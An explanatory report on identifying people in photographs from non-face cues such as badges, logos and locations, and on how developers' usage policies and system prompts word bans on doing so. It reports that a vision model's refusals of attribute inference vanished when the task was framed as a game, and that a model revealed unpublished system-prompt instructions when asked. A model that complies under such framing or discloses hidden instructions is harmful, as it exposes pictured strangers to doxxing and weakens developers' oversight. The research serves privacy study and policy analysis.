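# Face-specific and general wording in AI developers' rules on identifying people in images

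## What besides a face can reveal who is in a photograph?

Vision-language models are AI systems that answer questions about images. They can sometimes name a person in a picture, but their developers restrict this use because it could let anyone with a phone find out who a stranger is. Some developers forbid facial recognition, some forbid naming a pictured person by any means, and some forbid identification only for purposes such as tracking or harassment. How much these differences in wording matter depends on how many ways a person can be identified from a photograph.

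Suppose a photo shows a woman speaking at a conference. She wears a name badge, her jacket carries her employer's logo, and the banner behind her gives the title and year of the event. A model could try to recognise her face, or it could read the badge. If the badge is too small to read, a model with a search tool could use the banner to find the conference programme, then look for the speaker from the company whose logo she wears. Reading the badge and searching the programme would both work just as well if her face were covered.

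### Routes to a name

Conventional facial recognition software turns a face into a string of numbers, compares it with those for faces in a database, and returns the closest matches. The database is the hard part to obtain. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* describes how Clearview AI, a company that offers face search to police, copied pictures from many websites and now claims to hold 30 billion. An officer who uploads a photo gets back other photos of the same person with their sources, and a source may give the person's name. A vision-language model on its own has no such database to search.

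A model can also draw on what it retained from training. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reports that an early GPT-4 could recognise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because its training data included many pictures of him, but could not recognise people with few images online. That put it far behind dedicated face search engines. Later models may recognise less famous people, but they are still unlikely to recognise an ordinary conference speaker this way.

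The remaining ways to identify someone in a photograph rely on contextual cues, meaning anything other than the face that helps to show who a person is. Contextual identification is working out a name from such cues, with or without a search tool. The simplest cue is text, such as a badge, a caption or a name plate on a desk. *According to Me* (2026) reports that its dataset of personal photos, videos and emails first went through automatic face blurring. A human team then checked every image and redacted the names on conference badges, along with ticket numbers, receipts and computer screens in the background.

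Tattoos, build and gait can also identify someone. A tattoo, like a face, helps only if there is something to compare it with, such as another picture that shows the same tattoo next to a name. Clothing works the same way over a shorter period. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes in its survey of the risks that person re-identification systems, which match the same individual across cameras or images, use clothing, gait and carried items as well as faces, and that some that rely on pose keep working after the person changes clothes. Companions can also reveal who someone is, since if everyone else in a team photo has a known name, the team list gives the last one. A place or an event limits the possibilities to people who had reason to be there, and a single web search can combine all of these clues.

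### How the cues add up

In information theory, one bit of information halves the number of candidates. Halving 8 billion 33 times leaves about one, so singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. The other numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, 500 people attended the conference, eight of them work for the company on the jacket, and only one of those eight gave a talk.

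| What the viewer has used | Candidates left | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8,000,000,000 | about 33 |
| Event banner | 500 | about 9 |
| Employer's logo | 8 | 3 |
| Her role as a speaker | 1 | 0 |

The banner provides about 24 bits of the information needed to identify her, the logo provides six more, and her place on the stage provides the last three. If two people from the company gave talks, one bit would be missing, and the slide on the screen or the time on a wall clock would probably supply it. A legible badge with an uncommon full name would be enough to identify her without these other clues.

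Zero bits means that only one person fits the description, but finding her name also requires a published list that connects the description with a name, such as an online conference programme. The number of bits each cue provides also depends on the other cues, and on the cue being true. If the company hosted the event and half the audience wore its jackets, the logo would provide one bit instead of six. If she had borrowed the jacket, the logo would lead to the wrong person.

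### Recognition without a visible face

Well before vision-language models existed, researchers measured how accurately cues other than the face identify people. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that recognised people in Flickr albums from the head, body and scene together. For each of the roughly 600 people in the test set, the system learned from about ten photos tagged with the person's identity, then had to identify that person in untagged photos. When the tagged and untagged photos came from the same event, the system was right 86.4% of the time with all heads visible and 71.3% of the time with a black box over every head, including those in the tagged photos.

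Across different events, where clothes, lighting and surroundings had changed, accuracy was 51.1% with heads visible and 23.9% with black boxes over them. The lower figure is still about 12 times chance, but the drop in accuracy across events suggests that much of what the system used was specific to one day. In a test on the validation photos, with a black box over only the head of the person being identified, comparing that person with the others in the same album raised accuracy across events from 15% to 39%. Oh and colleagues think this is partly because the visible heads rule out other candidates.

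Picking one person out of 600 takes about 9 bits of information, almost exactly what is still needed in the conference example after the banner has narrowed the candidates. This result is therefore evidence about the last stage of narrowing. Unlike a stranger with one photo, the system had a list that was certain to include the right person, and ten labelled examples of each person on it.

When a photograph is famous, the picture as a whole can be enough to identify the person in it. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the public figure's face with a synthetic one in each of 132 well-known images and asked 36 models who was shown. Six of the models named the erased person for at least half of the images, and the highest rate was 72.7%. Since the real face was gone, the name had to come from the composition that the model remembered. For 55 of the images, Kimi-K3, a large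 model with publicly available weights, could tell the replacement face from the original when it saw the faces alone. It still named the erased person in 30.9% of its answers when it saw those photographs whole, so an inability to tell the faces apart does not fully explain the results.

A model may recognize a photograph itself if the picture circulated widely enough to appear in its training data, which snapshots from a trade conference rarely do. This makes it hard to check whether a model obeys a ban on facial recognition, because a model that correctly names a celebrity may not have used the celebrity's face.

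### Attributes and locations

Most people don't appear in famous photographs, so the useful cues for them are partial ones, such as a profession, a home town or an approximate age. There is more research on these cues. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, most of which showed no person. They labelled by hand what the photos revealed about eight attributes of the people who posted them: sex, age, occupation, income, education, marital status, place of residence and the place in the picture. They also checked the labels against the posters' recent comments. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, got 77.6% of the 554 labels right, and 76.4% of the labels for photos in which no part of a person was visible.

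In one example, the model recognised a football team's logo on the wall of a dormitory room and concluded that the occupant probably came from Wisconsin. If the inference is correct, knowing the state, which has about six million inhabitants, provides about 10 of the 33 bits in the conference example. When the model spotted a document too small to read, it could also mark the region for enlargement. This automatic zooming raised the share of precise answers on place of residence by 6.5 percentage points.

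The 77.6% score measures how closely the model matched a human investigator with unlimited time and a web browser, because the labels include only what such an investigator could work out. It does not measure how much an average photo gives away. GPT-4V's safeguards led it to refuse 54.5% of the questions when Tömekçe and colleagues asked them plainly, but it refused none when they framed the task as a game and added hints on how to reason. The strongest finding may be how much time and money the model saved. People took about 40 hours to label the set, or roughly $1,400 in wages, while the model took five minutes and cost $12.

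Several photos of the same person reveal more than one does. For *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers, who each supplied ten photos and the true answers on 12 attributes, including age, region, income and personality type. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a single strong prompt, averaged 79.7 out of 100. In a smaller trial with photos from 50 volunteers, cutting the number of photos from ten to five lowered its average to 62.2. The researchers also built HolmesEye, a system of several cooperating models. One model extracts details from single photos and from groups of three, and another combines the details and generates follow-up questions about missing information. HolmesEye averaged 90.5, with 94.3 for occupation and 96.3 for region. Fifty human judges, who could use search engines, averaged 75.5 on a sample of 50 of the volunteers.

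These scores are only approximate. Many attributes earned partial credit, so a score of 90.5 does not mean that nine facts in ten were exactly right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the answers on occupation and region, including its own, and some volunteers submitted similar public images instead of their own. Stricter grading could shrink the advantage over human judges. The benefit of extra photos is still plausible, because each one may show another clue, such as a uniform or a street sign. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark that tested more than 50 models on nine kinds of task and covered 36 privacy-related attributes, supports the general point. It finds that the main risk comes from reasoning that links attributes across images, more than from perception alone.

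Location can be measured more objectively, because a guess can be compared with map coordinates. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, many of them staged to resemble selfies or snapshots at private homes. They asked 13 models "Where is it?" and compared the answers with the coordinates the phones had stored. They also gave the task to 268 people without special training in the subject. OpenAI runs its own city-level location test.

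GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78% of the photos, with a median error of 4.35 km on those. For 17.4% of all the photos, its answer was within 564 metres, the distance at which California's privacy law begins to treat a location as precise. The human participants had a median error of 37.2 km and came that close for 6.0%. The strongest models most often used clues such as architectural style, vegetation, light, licence plate patterns and the text on street signs. A face is of little use for this task, and blurring the more obvious clues gave only limited protection because the models used others instead.

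Luo and colleagues also express the leak in bits, though they start from the land area of the Earth and not from its population. Leaving out a factor of 100 that they add for readability, their measure is:

leak = H(v) + v × log₂( A / (π × m × d) )

Here v is the share of photos with a usable answer, A is the land area of the Earth, m is the median error and d is the mean error. H(v) is the information conveyed by whether the model answers, equal to −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v). The result is 16.3 bits per photo for GPT-5 and 13.1 for the human participants, a difference of roughly three more halvings of the search area. One cannot simply subtract these bits from the 33, because people are concentrated on a small part of the land. In a city with an illustrative 3,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, a circle with GPT-5's median error as its radius still holds about 180,000 people, so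 identifying one of them takes another 17 bits.

Tools appear to close part of that gap. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* gives a median error of 1.09 km for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on photos of people at private homes across the United States when the model could search the web and zoom into the image. Without tools, o3's median error on the California photos was 5.46 km. The two sets of photos differ, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement.

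### From cues to a name by searching

Details such as an occupation and a neighbourhood can reveal a person's name when someone looks them up. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this step using text instead of photos. The material included AOL users' search logs, which became a well-known privacy incident in 2006 because people could be traced through their queries even though the logs contained no names. The researchers removed histories in which users had searched for themselves, picked 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and gave them to a Gemini agent with web access. They could corroborate ten of the agent's identifications from public evidence.

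One of the ten users was identified in much the same way as the person in the conference photo. The queries pointed to a specialised profession, certain local institutions and a particular kind of venue. No single clue identified the user, but together with public records the clues left only one person. The researchers chose the 40 histories for their richness, so ten out of 40 is not an estimate for search histories in general. Ko and colleagues report a count instead of a success rate because nobody knows how many of the histories could be traced.

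They also built a benchmark with known answers. Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right individual in 16 of 20 cases, although the task was framed as ordinary analysis and did not ask for an identity. If the same happens with images, a user who only wants a caption for an event photo could receive a name. A photo adds a step, since the model must first extract the cues, and errors at each step carry over into the next. A model can therefore be good at guessing occupations and at searching but less successful at naming strangers. Outside testers have measured more directly whether models name the people in pictures.

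### Rules and the documents that contain them

A face-specific rule forbids identification by facial recognition or other biometric methods, which measure the body. A general rule forbids naming a person in an image, whatever the evidence. A purpose-based rule forbids identification for stated purposes, such as tracking or harassment. For the conference photo, a face-specific rule clearly covers a search in a face database, and a general rule also covers reading the badge. A purpose-based rule would allow naming the speaker for an organiser who needs a caption, but not for a man who wants to follow her to her hotel.

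Developers publish such rules, or descriptions of them, in several kinds of document, and not all of these are binding. A system card is a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, published with the model. According to Understanding AI, the system card for GPT-4's image features described the risks of image recognition and what OpenAI was doing about them. A system card binds nobody, but it often gives the clearest account of what the developer trained the model to refuse. Developer documentation is the technical guide for customers who build on a model, and it often lists things the model will not do. Whether those customers must also follow it depends on their contract.

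A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It places no duty on the user, who may never see it. In the benchmark by Ko and colleagues, a system prompt that stressed privacy suppressed the linking of records, but the agents then did worse at their assigned tasks. A usage policy is a contract-like set of rules for what customers may do with a developer's models. It binds the customers, who can lose access if they break it.

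## What do usage policies forbid, and where does their wording come from?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all restrict how customers may identify people, but their rules differ in scope. OpenAI's service terms, but not its better-known usage policies, forbid using images to help identify anyone. Anthropic treats facial recognition as a misuse of private data and a form of tracking, and it forbids unmasking anonymous people to harm them. Microsoft forbids identifying people from their faces or other physical characteristics. Much of the wording about biometrics closely follows European law, which treats a face template differently from a name badge.

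### OpenAI

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective 20 November 2026 forbids customers from trying to compromise other people's privacy, including by aggregating, monitoring, profiling or distributing "private or sensitive information" without the person's authorisation. It also lists uses that OpenAI never allows, including two that concern recognising faces or bodies: "facial recognition databases without data subject consent" and "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces".

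Neither describes a person who uploads one photo from last month's conference and asks who is in it, since one photo is not a database and the identification is not in real time. The sentence on private information might apply, but a speaker's name is hardly private if the organisers printed it in the programme. A reader of this document alone could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's customers are allowed to identify one person in one picture.

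OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, also restrict identifying people in images. Under their section on images and video, customers "may not use Visual Capabilities to assist in identifying a person". Visual Capabilities is OpenAI's name for its models' ability to accept images and videos as input. Customers also may not use it to solicit or infer private or sensitive information about a person.

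This is a general rule that applies when an image or video is used as input, and it mentions neither faces nor biometrics. The word "assist" extends it to partial help, such as enlarging a badge so that the user can read it. The section has no exception for public figures or for people who have agreed to be identified. On a literal reading, a museum could not ask who sat for a portrait. OpenAI seems unlikely to take action against the museum, but the wording would allow it to.

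The two documents do not contradict each other, because nothing in the usage policies permits identification. OpenAI also requires customers of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, to follow the applicable technical documentation. The documentation is therefore part of those customers' contract.

OpenAI can make exceptions for chosen partners, case by case. It describes these as exceptions to the usage policies, so a partner that wanted to name people in photos might also need a waiver of the service terms. Law enforcement uses now need OpenAI's review and approval. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the equivalent clause mentioned only national security and intelligence. That version's clauses on face databases and real-time identification had the same wording as the current ones, and *We're updating our Usage Policies* lists no change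 to the privacy rules among the November 2026 revisions.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who use Anthropic's models through another company's app. Its privacy section forbids misusing private information or collecting it without permission, and the examples include "biometric or neural data (including facial recognition)". Its surveillance section forbids targeting or tracking people without their consent by means such as monitoring their location, biometrics, movements or associations, and gives "using our products for facial recognition" as an example.

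The wording on privacy is odd because it lists facial recognition, which is a technique, alongside kinds of data. The wording on surveillance may prohibit facial recognition only when it is used to track people without consent, in which case customers could still use it on people who agree. Or it may treat all facial recognition as prohibited tracking. The first reading fits the section better, because Anthropic exempts tracking that people have agreed to, such as in a consumer app where the user has opted in. On either reading, taking a name from a badge is not facial recognition, although using the name to monitor the woman's movements would still break the rule.

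Another clause bars customers from using any method to identify, unmask or locate people "from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Anthropic gives doxxing, the hostile publication of someone's personal details, as an example. The rule depends on the customer's purpose and also requires that the target acted anonymously or under a pseudonym. Someone who posts selfies under a false name clearly meets that condition, but a speaker who wore a name badge on a public stage probably does not. The clause also forbids compiling dossiers on individuals for the same harmful ends, whether or not they acted anonymously.

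"Surveil" is the broadest of these purposes, because a person can watch someone without meaning to injure them. A user who is only curious about a stranger's name has none of the listed purposes. Anthropic also exempts journalism and content moderation from the surveillance section, unless someone uses them for the prohibited purposes. A reporter could therefore try to identify an official in a leaked photo, but not in order to harass the official.

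Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective 15 September 2023, once had a clause that came closer to a general rule. It barred businesses from gathering information on people "in order to track, target or report on their identity", and gave facial recognition as one example among several. The clause did not depend on the method, so it applied to reporting someone's identity after reading a badge as well as after matching a face. It was still limited by its heading, which referred to covert tracking, targeting and surveillance, and it applied only to businesses. The rule for all users prohibited targeting or tracking a person's location, behaviour or communication without consent, and did not mention identity.

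Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June 2024, applied the same rules to businesses and consumers and dropped the phrase about identity. The new clause prohibited targeting or tracking someone's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent, again with facial recognition as an example. In its announcement, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic said under the heading "Clearer privacy protections" that it had always prohibited gathering information to report on someone's identity. Anthropic therefore probably did not intend to relax the rule, but a customer who read only the new policy would not have found that prohibition.

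Anthropic's current tracking clause is broader than the one from 2024. It lists six things customers may not monitor, up from three, and includes the "analysis of previously collected data". Using old photos to track people can therefore violate this clause, but not OpenAI's clause on real-time identification. Identification again has its own clause, on unmasking, but Anthropic has tied it to harm.

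Anthropic has described most of its recent revisions as clarifications. It wrote in *Usage policy update* (2025) that its new language on law enforcement did not change what it allowed. It described most of the latest changes in similar terms in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and added that they drew on recent misuse, including surveillance. Some differences could still affect customers. The 2023 and 2024 policies let certain law enforcement agencies analyse data to locate missing persons, but the current policy does not name that exception. An agency using photos this way might now need a special contract, which Anthropic can offer to some government customers.

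Anthropic's automated safeguards may block an output, but a block does not in itself mean that the user has violated the usage policy. A refusal to name someone in a photo is therefore weak evidence of what the policy forbids.

### Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, under its own code of conduct. As of November 2024, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* had two overlapping clauses on identification. One prohibited identifying people or verifying their identities from their faces or other "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics". It made exceptions for approved uses in media and entertainment and for accessibility. The other prohibited identification "based on media containing people's faces".

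These phrases can lead to different results. If a customer identifies the conference speaker by her badge, the identification relies on a photo that contains her face, but not on the face itself. Read literally, the second clause would forbid this. If the customer first cropped the photo to show only the badge, the ban on media containing faces would no longer apply, even though the evidence and the answer would be the same.

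Microsoft may not have intended such a broad rule. The clause on media had no exceptions, so a literal reading would make the exceptions in the other clause almost useless. A broadcaster with permission to identify people by their faces would nearly always be working with media that contain faces. The drafters may have treated the two phrases as equivalent.

In May 2024, Microsoft revised the code to prohibit using the service for facial recognition by or for US police departments. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* contrasted this with an earlier version, which prohibited any user from identifying people with media containing faces. Both clauses were in the code in November 2024, so the new one did not replace the old.

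Microsoft dropped the wording about media in 2025. That February, it merged its codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech into an Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, which it revised on 1 April. Customers may not use the services to identify or verify people based on "faces, voices, or other physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics". Microsoft now exempts only customers it has approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring. The clause covers identifying a person by her gait, which is a behavioural characteristic, but not by the logo on her jacket, which isn't a characteristic of her body or behaviour.

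The same code has two relevant clauses that do not depend on bodily features. One is based on purpose and forbids unlawful tracking, surveillance, stalking or harassment. The other forbids identifying individuals in real time or near real time using "any of their personal data" without their valid consent. Personal data include names, so this clause would apply to someone who used camera glasses to read strangers' badges and look them up as they walked past. It would not apply to someone who uploaded a photo from last year's conference to identify the people in it, because that is not close to real time.

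### What the law means by identification

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, uses both a broad and a narrow concept of identification. The broad one appears in its definition of personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified "directly or indirectly". A name, location data, or factors specific to a person's economic, cultural or social identity can identify someone. The speaker's badge, her employer's logo and the event banner can all help identify her in this sense.

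Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding on its own, includes cost, time and available technology among the factors to consider, so the savings that Tömekçe and colleagues measured are legally relevant. If a model can infer in minutes what took people 40 hours, more photos may count as information about an identifiable person.

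Biometric data, the narrow concept, are personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Under another recital, a photograph counts as biometric data only when somebody processes it through a specific technical means that allows the unique identification or authentication of a person. A conference organiser who stores a speaker's picture without such processing therefore holds personal data but not biometric data.

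Microsoft's *Transparency note* uses the term "facial template" for the numbers that facial recognition software compares. Face detection only finds where the faces are in a picture and creates no template. Under the GDPR, an organisation that uses biometric data, such as a facial template, to identify people uniquely needs a special justification, such as explicit consent. Reading a badge normally requires only an ordinary legal basis. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not apply to a private user who asks a chatbot for a stranger's name.

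The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition than the GDPR. It defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity, by comparing the person's biometric data with those of individuals in a database. This covers a face search engine but not a model that reads a badge. It is less clear whether it covers a vision-language model that recognises a celebrity's face from its training, without a separate database of faces. A court might treat this as equivalent to comparison with a database, although the wording makes that difficult.

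Article 5 of the EU AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises them for customers. One is the untargeted scraping of face pictures from websites or CCTV footage to build or enlarge a facial recognition database. Another is real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except when it is strictly necessary to find missing persons or certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or identify suspects of certain crimes. An ordinary user who uploads one photo of a stranger does neither.

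In the United States, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to inform people and obtain a written release before collecting biometric identifiers, which include scans of "hand or face geometry". The Act expressly excludes photographs, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. A tattoo that reveals someone's name can therefore be personal data in Europe, even though a description of it is not a biometric identifier in Illinois.

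Companies have argued that the exclusion of photographs also covers measurements taken from them. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois rejected this argument and allowed a claim to proceed over face templates that Google had allegedly made from uploaded pictures. The GDPR makes a similar distinction between a picture and a measurement of the face. People can sue under the Act for damages of at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which gives developers a financial reason to be more careful with faces than with badges. It is an open question whether a vision-language model scans face geometry when it converts a whole image into numbers.

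### Statutory phrases in the policies

The table compares three of the Article 5 prohibitions with the closest clauses in the developers' rules.

| Practice | EU AI Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building face databases | Ban on untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban unless the data subjects consent | No separate clause | Ban in nearly the same words as the Act |
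| Real-time identification | Ban for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions | Ban for all users in public spaces | No separate clause, but a ban on tracking without consent | Ban without consent, whatever personal data the user relies on |
| Inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data | Ban for a fixed list of traits | Broader ban on classifying people by biometric data | Ban for the same list | Ban for the same list, with exceptions similar to the Act's |

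Microsoft says it designed its 2025 code to align better with emerging AI regulations, such as the EU AI Act. The code's clause on face databases includes the Act's reference to CCTV footage. The phrase "physical, physiological, or behavioral characteristics" matches the GDPR's definition of biometric data and was already in Microsoft's 2024 code for Azure OpenAI.

The evidence that OpenAI based its wording on the EU's AI Act is strong but indirect. Five of the six uses OpenAI bans outright correspond to practices in Article 5 of the Act, and its wording includes "data subject", the GDPR's term for the person whom the data concern. OpenAI recorded an update clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Article 5 bans began to apply. Its guidance on the AI Act also links the Act's bans to its usage policies. OpenAI does not state that it drafted the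 clauses from the Act, so that remains an inference.

If OpenAI did borrow the clauses, it also widened them. The Act's ban on real-time identification applies only to law enforcement, while OpenAI's applies to every customer. Someone who built a face database from photos of chosen individuals might avoid the Act's ban on untargeted scraping, but would still need their consent under OpenAI's rule.

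Anthropic may have taken its clause on biometric categorisation from the AI Act. The best evidence is that the clause, in its policy of June 2024, lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation. The AI Act has the same list in the same order, while the GDPR's list of sensitive data puts religious beliefs before trade union membership. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no such clause, and the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the company announced the change. Anthropic cited "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" as one factor in its updates but did not name the Act, so the link is again an inference.

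This does not explain Anthropic's wording on facial recognition, which was already in the 2023 policy. That policy listed facial recognition alongside covert tracking, battlefield management and predictive policing, which suggests that Anthropic was concerned more with surveillance by governments and businesses than with the legal definition of biometric data.

Anthropic's policy also forbids customers from violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", which brings in the law without copying its terms. The GDPR defines personal data broadly, so an organisation subject to it could break Anthropic's rules by misusing a name from a badge, even though no clause mentions badges. The same use of the name might be acceptable from a customer in a country with weaker privacy laws, or from a private user covered by the GDPR's household exemption.

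OpenAI's general rule has no direct model in the three statutes, since none of them prohibits helping to identify a person in a photograph as such. The law may still have been one reason for the rule. According to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*, the company withheld facial recognition and analysis features in 2023 because they might cause legal problems where using biometric data requires consent. A rule against all identification from images would reduce that risk. It would also be easier to enforce, because OpenAI would not have to establish whether a correct name came from the face, the badge or a famous picture in the model's training data. This is an inference too, since OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in its service terms.

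## What are the models themselves told to do?

A usage policy binds customers, but developers separately control whether the model names someone, either by writing instructions into a system prompt or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Both kinds of rule tend to be broader than the usage policies. In 2024 Anthropic told some of its Claude models never to name anyone in a picture that contained a face, although its usage policy had no such ban. It later left this instruction out of system prompts it published for newer models, but its developer documentation still describes Claude as refusing to name people in images. OpenAI trains its models to refuse too. For recorded voices, OpenAI's rule depends on the kind of evidence used to identify the speaker.

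### The face-blind clause

Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) archives the instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's website and in its mobile apps. The image instructions in the Claude Sonnet 3.5 prompt dated 12 July 2024 require the model to respond "as if it is completely face blind". People with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, can see a face but cannot tell whose it is.

If a human face appears anywhere in the image, the model must not name "any humans in the image", including someone standing with their back to the camera. If there is no face, the model should "respond normally", so the rule does not cover a close-up of a name badge or a tattooed arm. This condition is easy to apply because the model only has to detect a face, not work out where a name came from.

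The ban is general. Claude "never identifies or names" the people in the picture, whatever the evidence, so it could not name the conference speaker even if her badge were legible. It also must not imply that it recognises anyone, or mention details that it "could only know if it recognized who the person was". Without the rule about details, the model could withhold the speaker's name but mention the prize she won last year, and the user could find her with one search. The model may still describe her employer's logo, which it can see without knowing who she is.

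The comparison with face blindness does not quite fit the ban. A face-blind person can read a badge, and many use clothes, hair and voices to recognize people. If Claude behaved exactly like this, it would read out the speaker's name from her badge. The sentence with "never" is more specific and probably takes priority, but a model could plausibly transcribe the badge as text in the picture without treating that as naming the woman wearing it.

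Claude may ask the user who the person is. If the user supplies a name, Claude can discuss the named individual but must not confirm that this is the person in the image. A user could therefore say who the speaker is and get help introducing her talk. The ban on confirming matters most when the user has a short list of candidates. Eight people at the conference work for the company on the speaker's jacket, so if the model answered yes-or-no questions honestly, a user could find her name in at most seven guesses.

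The clause does not mention denials, but telling a user that a name is wrong would also imply recognition. A user who attaches the wrong name to a photo could therefore get a fluent reply about the wrong person. It is unclear whether Claude could point out that the badge shows a different name. Doing so would not require recognising anyone, but it would come close to identifying the woman.

Anthropic kept the wording the same in the three later prompts for Sonnet 3.5. From 9 September 2024 it published one version for text-only conversations and another for conversations with images, and only the second included the instruction. Neither version applied to Anthropic's API, so a company that built its own app on Claude did not automatically get the instruction.

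### When the clause disappeared

The table shows which of the prompts in Anthropic's documentation contain the clause.

| Date of the prompt | Model | Face-blind clause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Opus 3 and Haiku 3 | No |
| 12 July to 22 November 2024 | Sonnet 3.5 (four versions) | Yes |
| Headed 22 October 2024, but partly later | Haiku 3.5 | Yes, in stricter form |
| 24 February 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | No |
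| 22 May 2025 | Sonnet 4 | No |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | No |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | No |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | No |

For the Sonnet models, the clause disappeared between 22 November 2024 and 24 February 2025. Anthropic left it out when it wrote the prompt for a new model, Sonnet 3.7, rather than deleting it from an existing prompt.

The image version of the prompt for Haiku 3.5, a smaller and faster model, is headed 22 October 2024 but lists Sonnet 3.7 among the available models, so Anthropic must have revised it around February 2025 or later. In that version the clause begins with the word "CRITICAL" and applies even to "famous celebrities, business people, or politicians". It also gives a person's occupation and notable accomplishments as examples of details Claude should not reveal. Developers usually add wording like this in response to mistakes, so Haiku 3.5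 may have been naming celebrities or hinting at their identities, although Anthropic does not explain the change.

Anthropic was therefore instructing Haiku 3.5 more firmly at about the time it gave Sonnet 3.7 no instruction. This makes it unlikely that the company had decided to let Claude name people. Sonnet 3.7 may have learned to refuse during training, which would have made the clause unnecessary. A missing clause also means little by itself. The older models Opus 3 and Haiku 3 could take images as input, and their prompts lacked the clause even in July 2024.

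### Instructions outside the published prompt

Alternatively, Anthropic may have moved the instruction somewhere the public does not see. The prompts for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 list several reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude during a conversation when a classifier (an automated filter) flags the user's message or another condition is met. One is called "image_reminder". The prompts explain the reminder for long conversations but do not give the text of this one.

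The reminder's name would suit a rule that Claude needs only when someone uploads a picture, and since September 2024 Anthropic had sent the face-blind clause only in those cases. But the reminder could equally be about explicit images or hidden instructions in a picture. The prompts from February and May 2025 list no reminders, so there is no sign that this one directly replaced the clause. Anthropic promises in its prompts never to send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions, so if this one concerns people in photos, it must add to the limits on naming them.

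Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (9 November 2026) list the same reminder, again without its text. The Opus 5 prompt's section on refusals covers child safety, weapons, malicious code and writing about public figures, but not naming people in pictures.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks changes to them, noticed that Fable 5.1's prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it produced detailed rules for using it (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). According to its output, the rules came from unpublished blocks of text that Anthropic adds when certain features, such as memory or web search, are switched on.

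This evidence is partly the model's own account of its instructions, and models sometimes invent such accounts. But the account was specific, and the tool had appeared in the prompt for the previous model, Fable 5. If there is a separate block for web search, a rule about looking up the people in a photo would fit naturally there. So although the published prompts are good evidence of what Anthropic tells Claude, the absence of a rule from them is only weak evidence that Claude isn't given one.

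### Rules about names and characters in Fable 5.1's prompt

Fable 5.1's prompt does have a rule about names, which bars Claude from using a name that "the person has not given", even if it could infer one from an email address, username or handle. In Anthropic's prompts "the person" usually means the user, so the rule seems to be about what Claude calls the people it talks to. Anthropic cannot have meant it to cover every name, because then Claude could not say who wrote *Hamlet*.

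Anthropic's reason would apply equally to photographs. A name that Claude supplies "is a claim about who someone is", and Claude has no way to verify it. This concern is more about accuracy than privacy, and the rule appears in the same passage as instructions about unverified facts and figures. If Anthropic extended the rule to images, it would cover guesses based on the speaker's jacket as well as those based on her face. A clear badge would be a harder case because it is fairly good evidence of her name, although she could be wearing a colleague's by mistake.

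The same prompt has a rule that directly addresses contextual cues, but it applies to cartoon characters. Claude must not draw a known character, and if the details in a request clearly point to one, it must treat the request as though the user had named the character. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic and declines to draw him.

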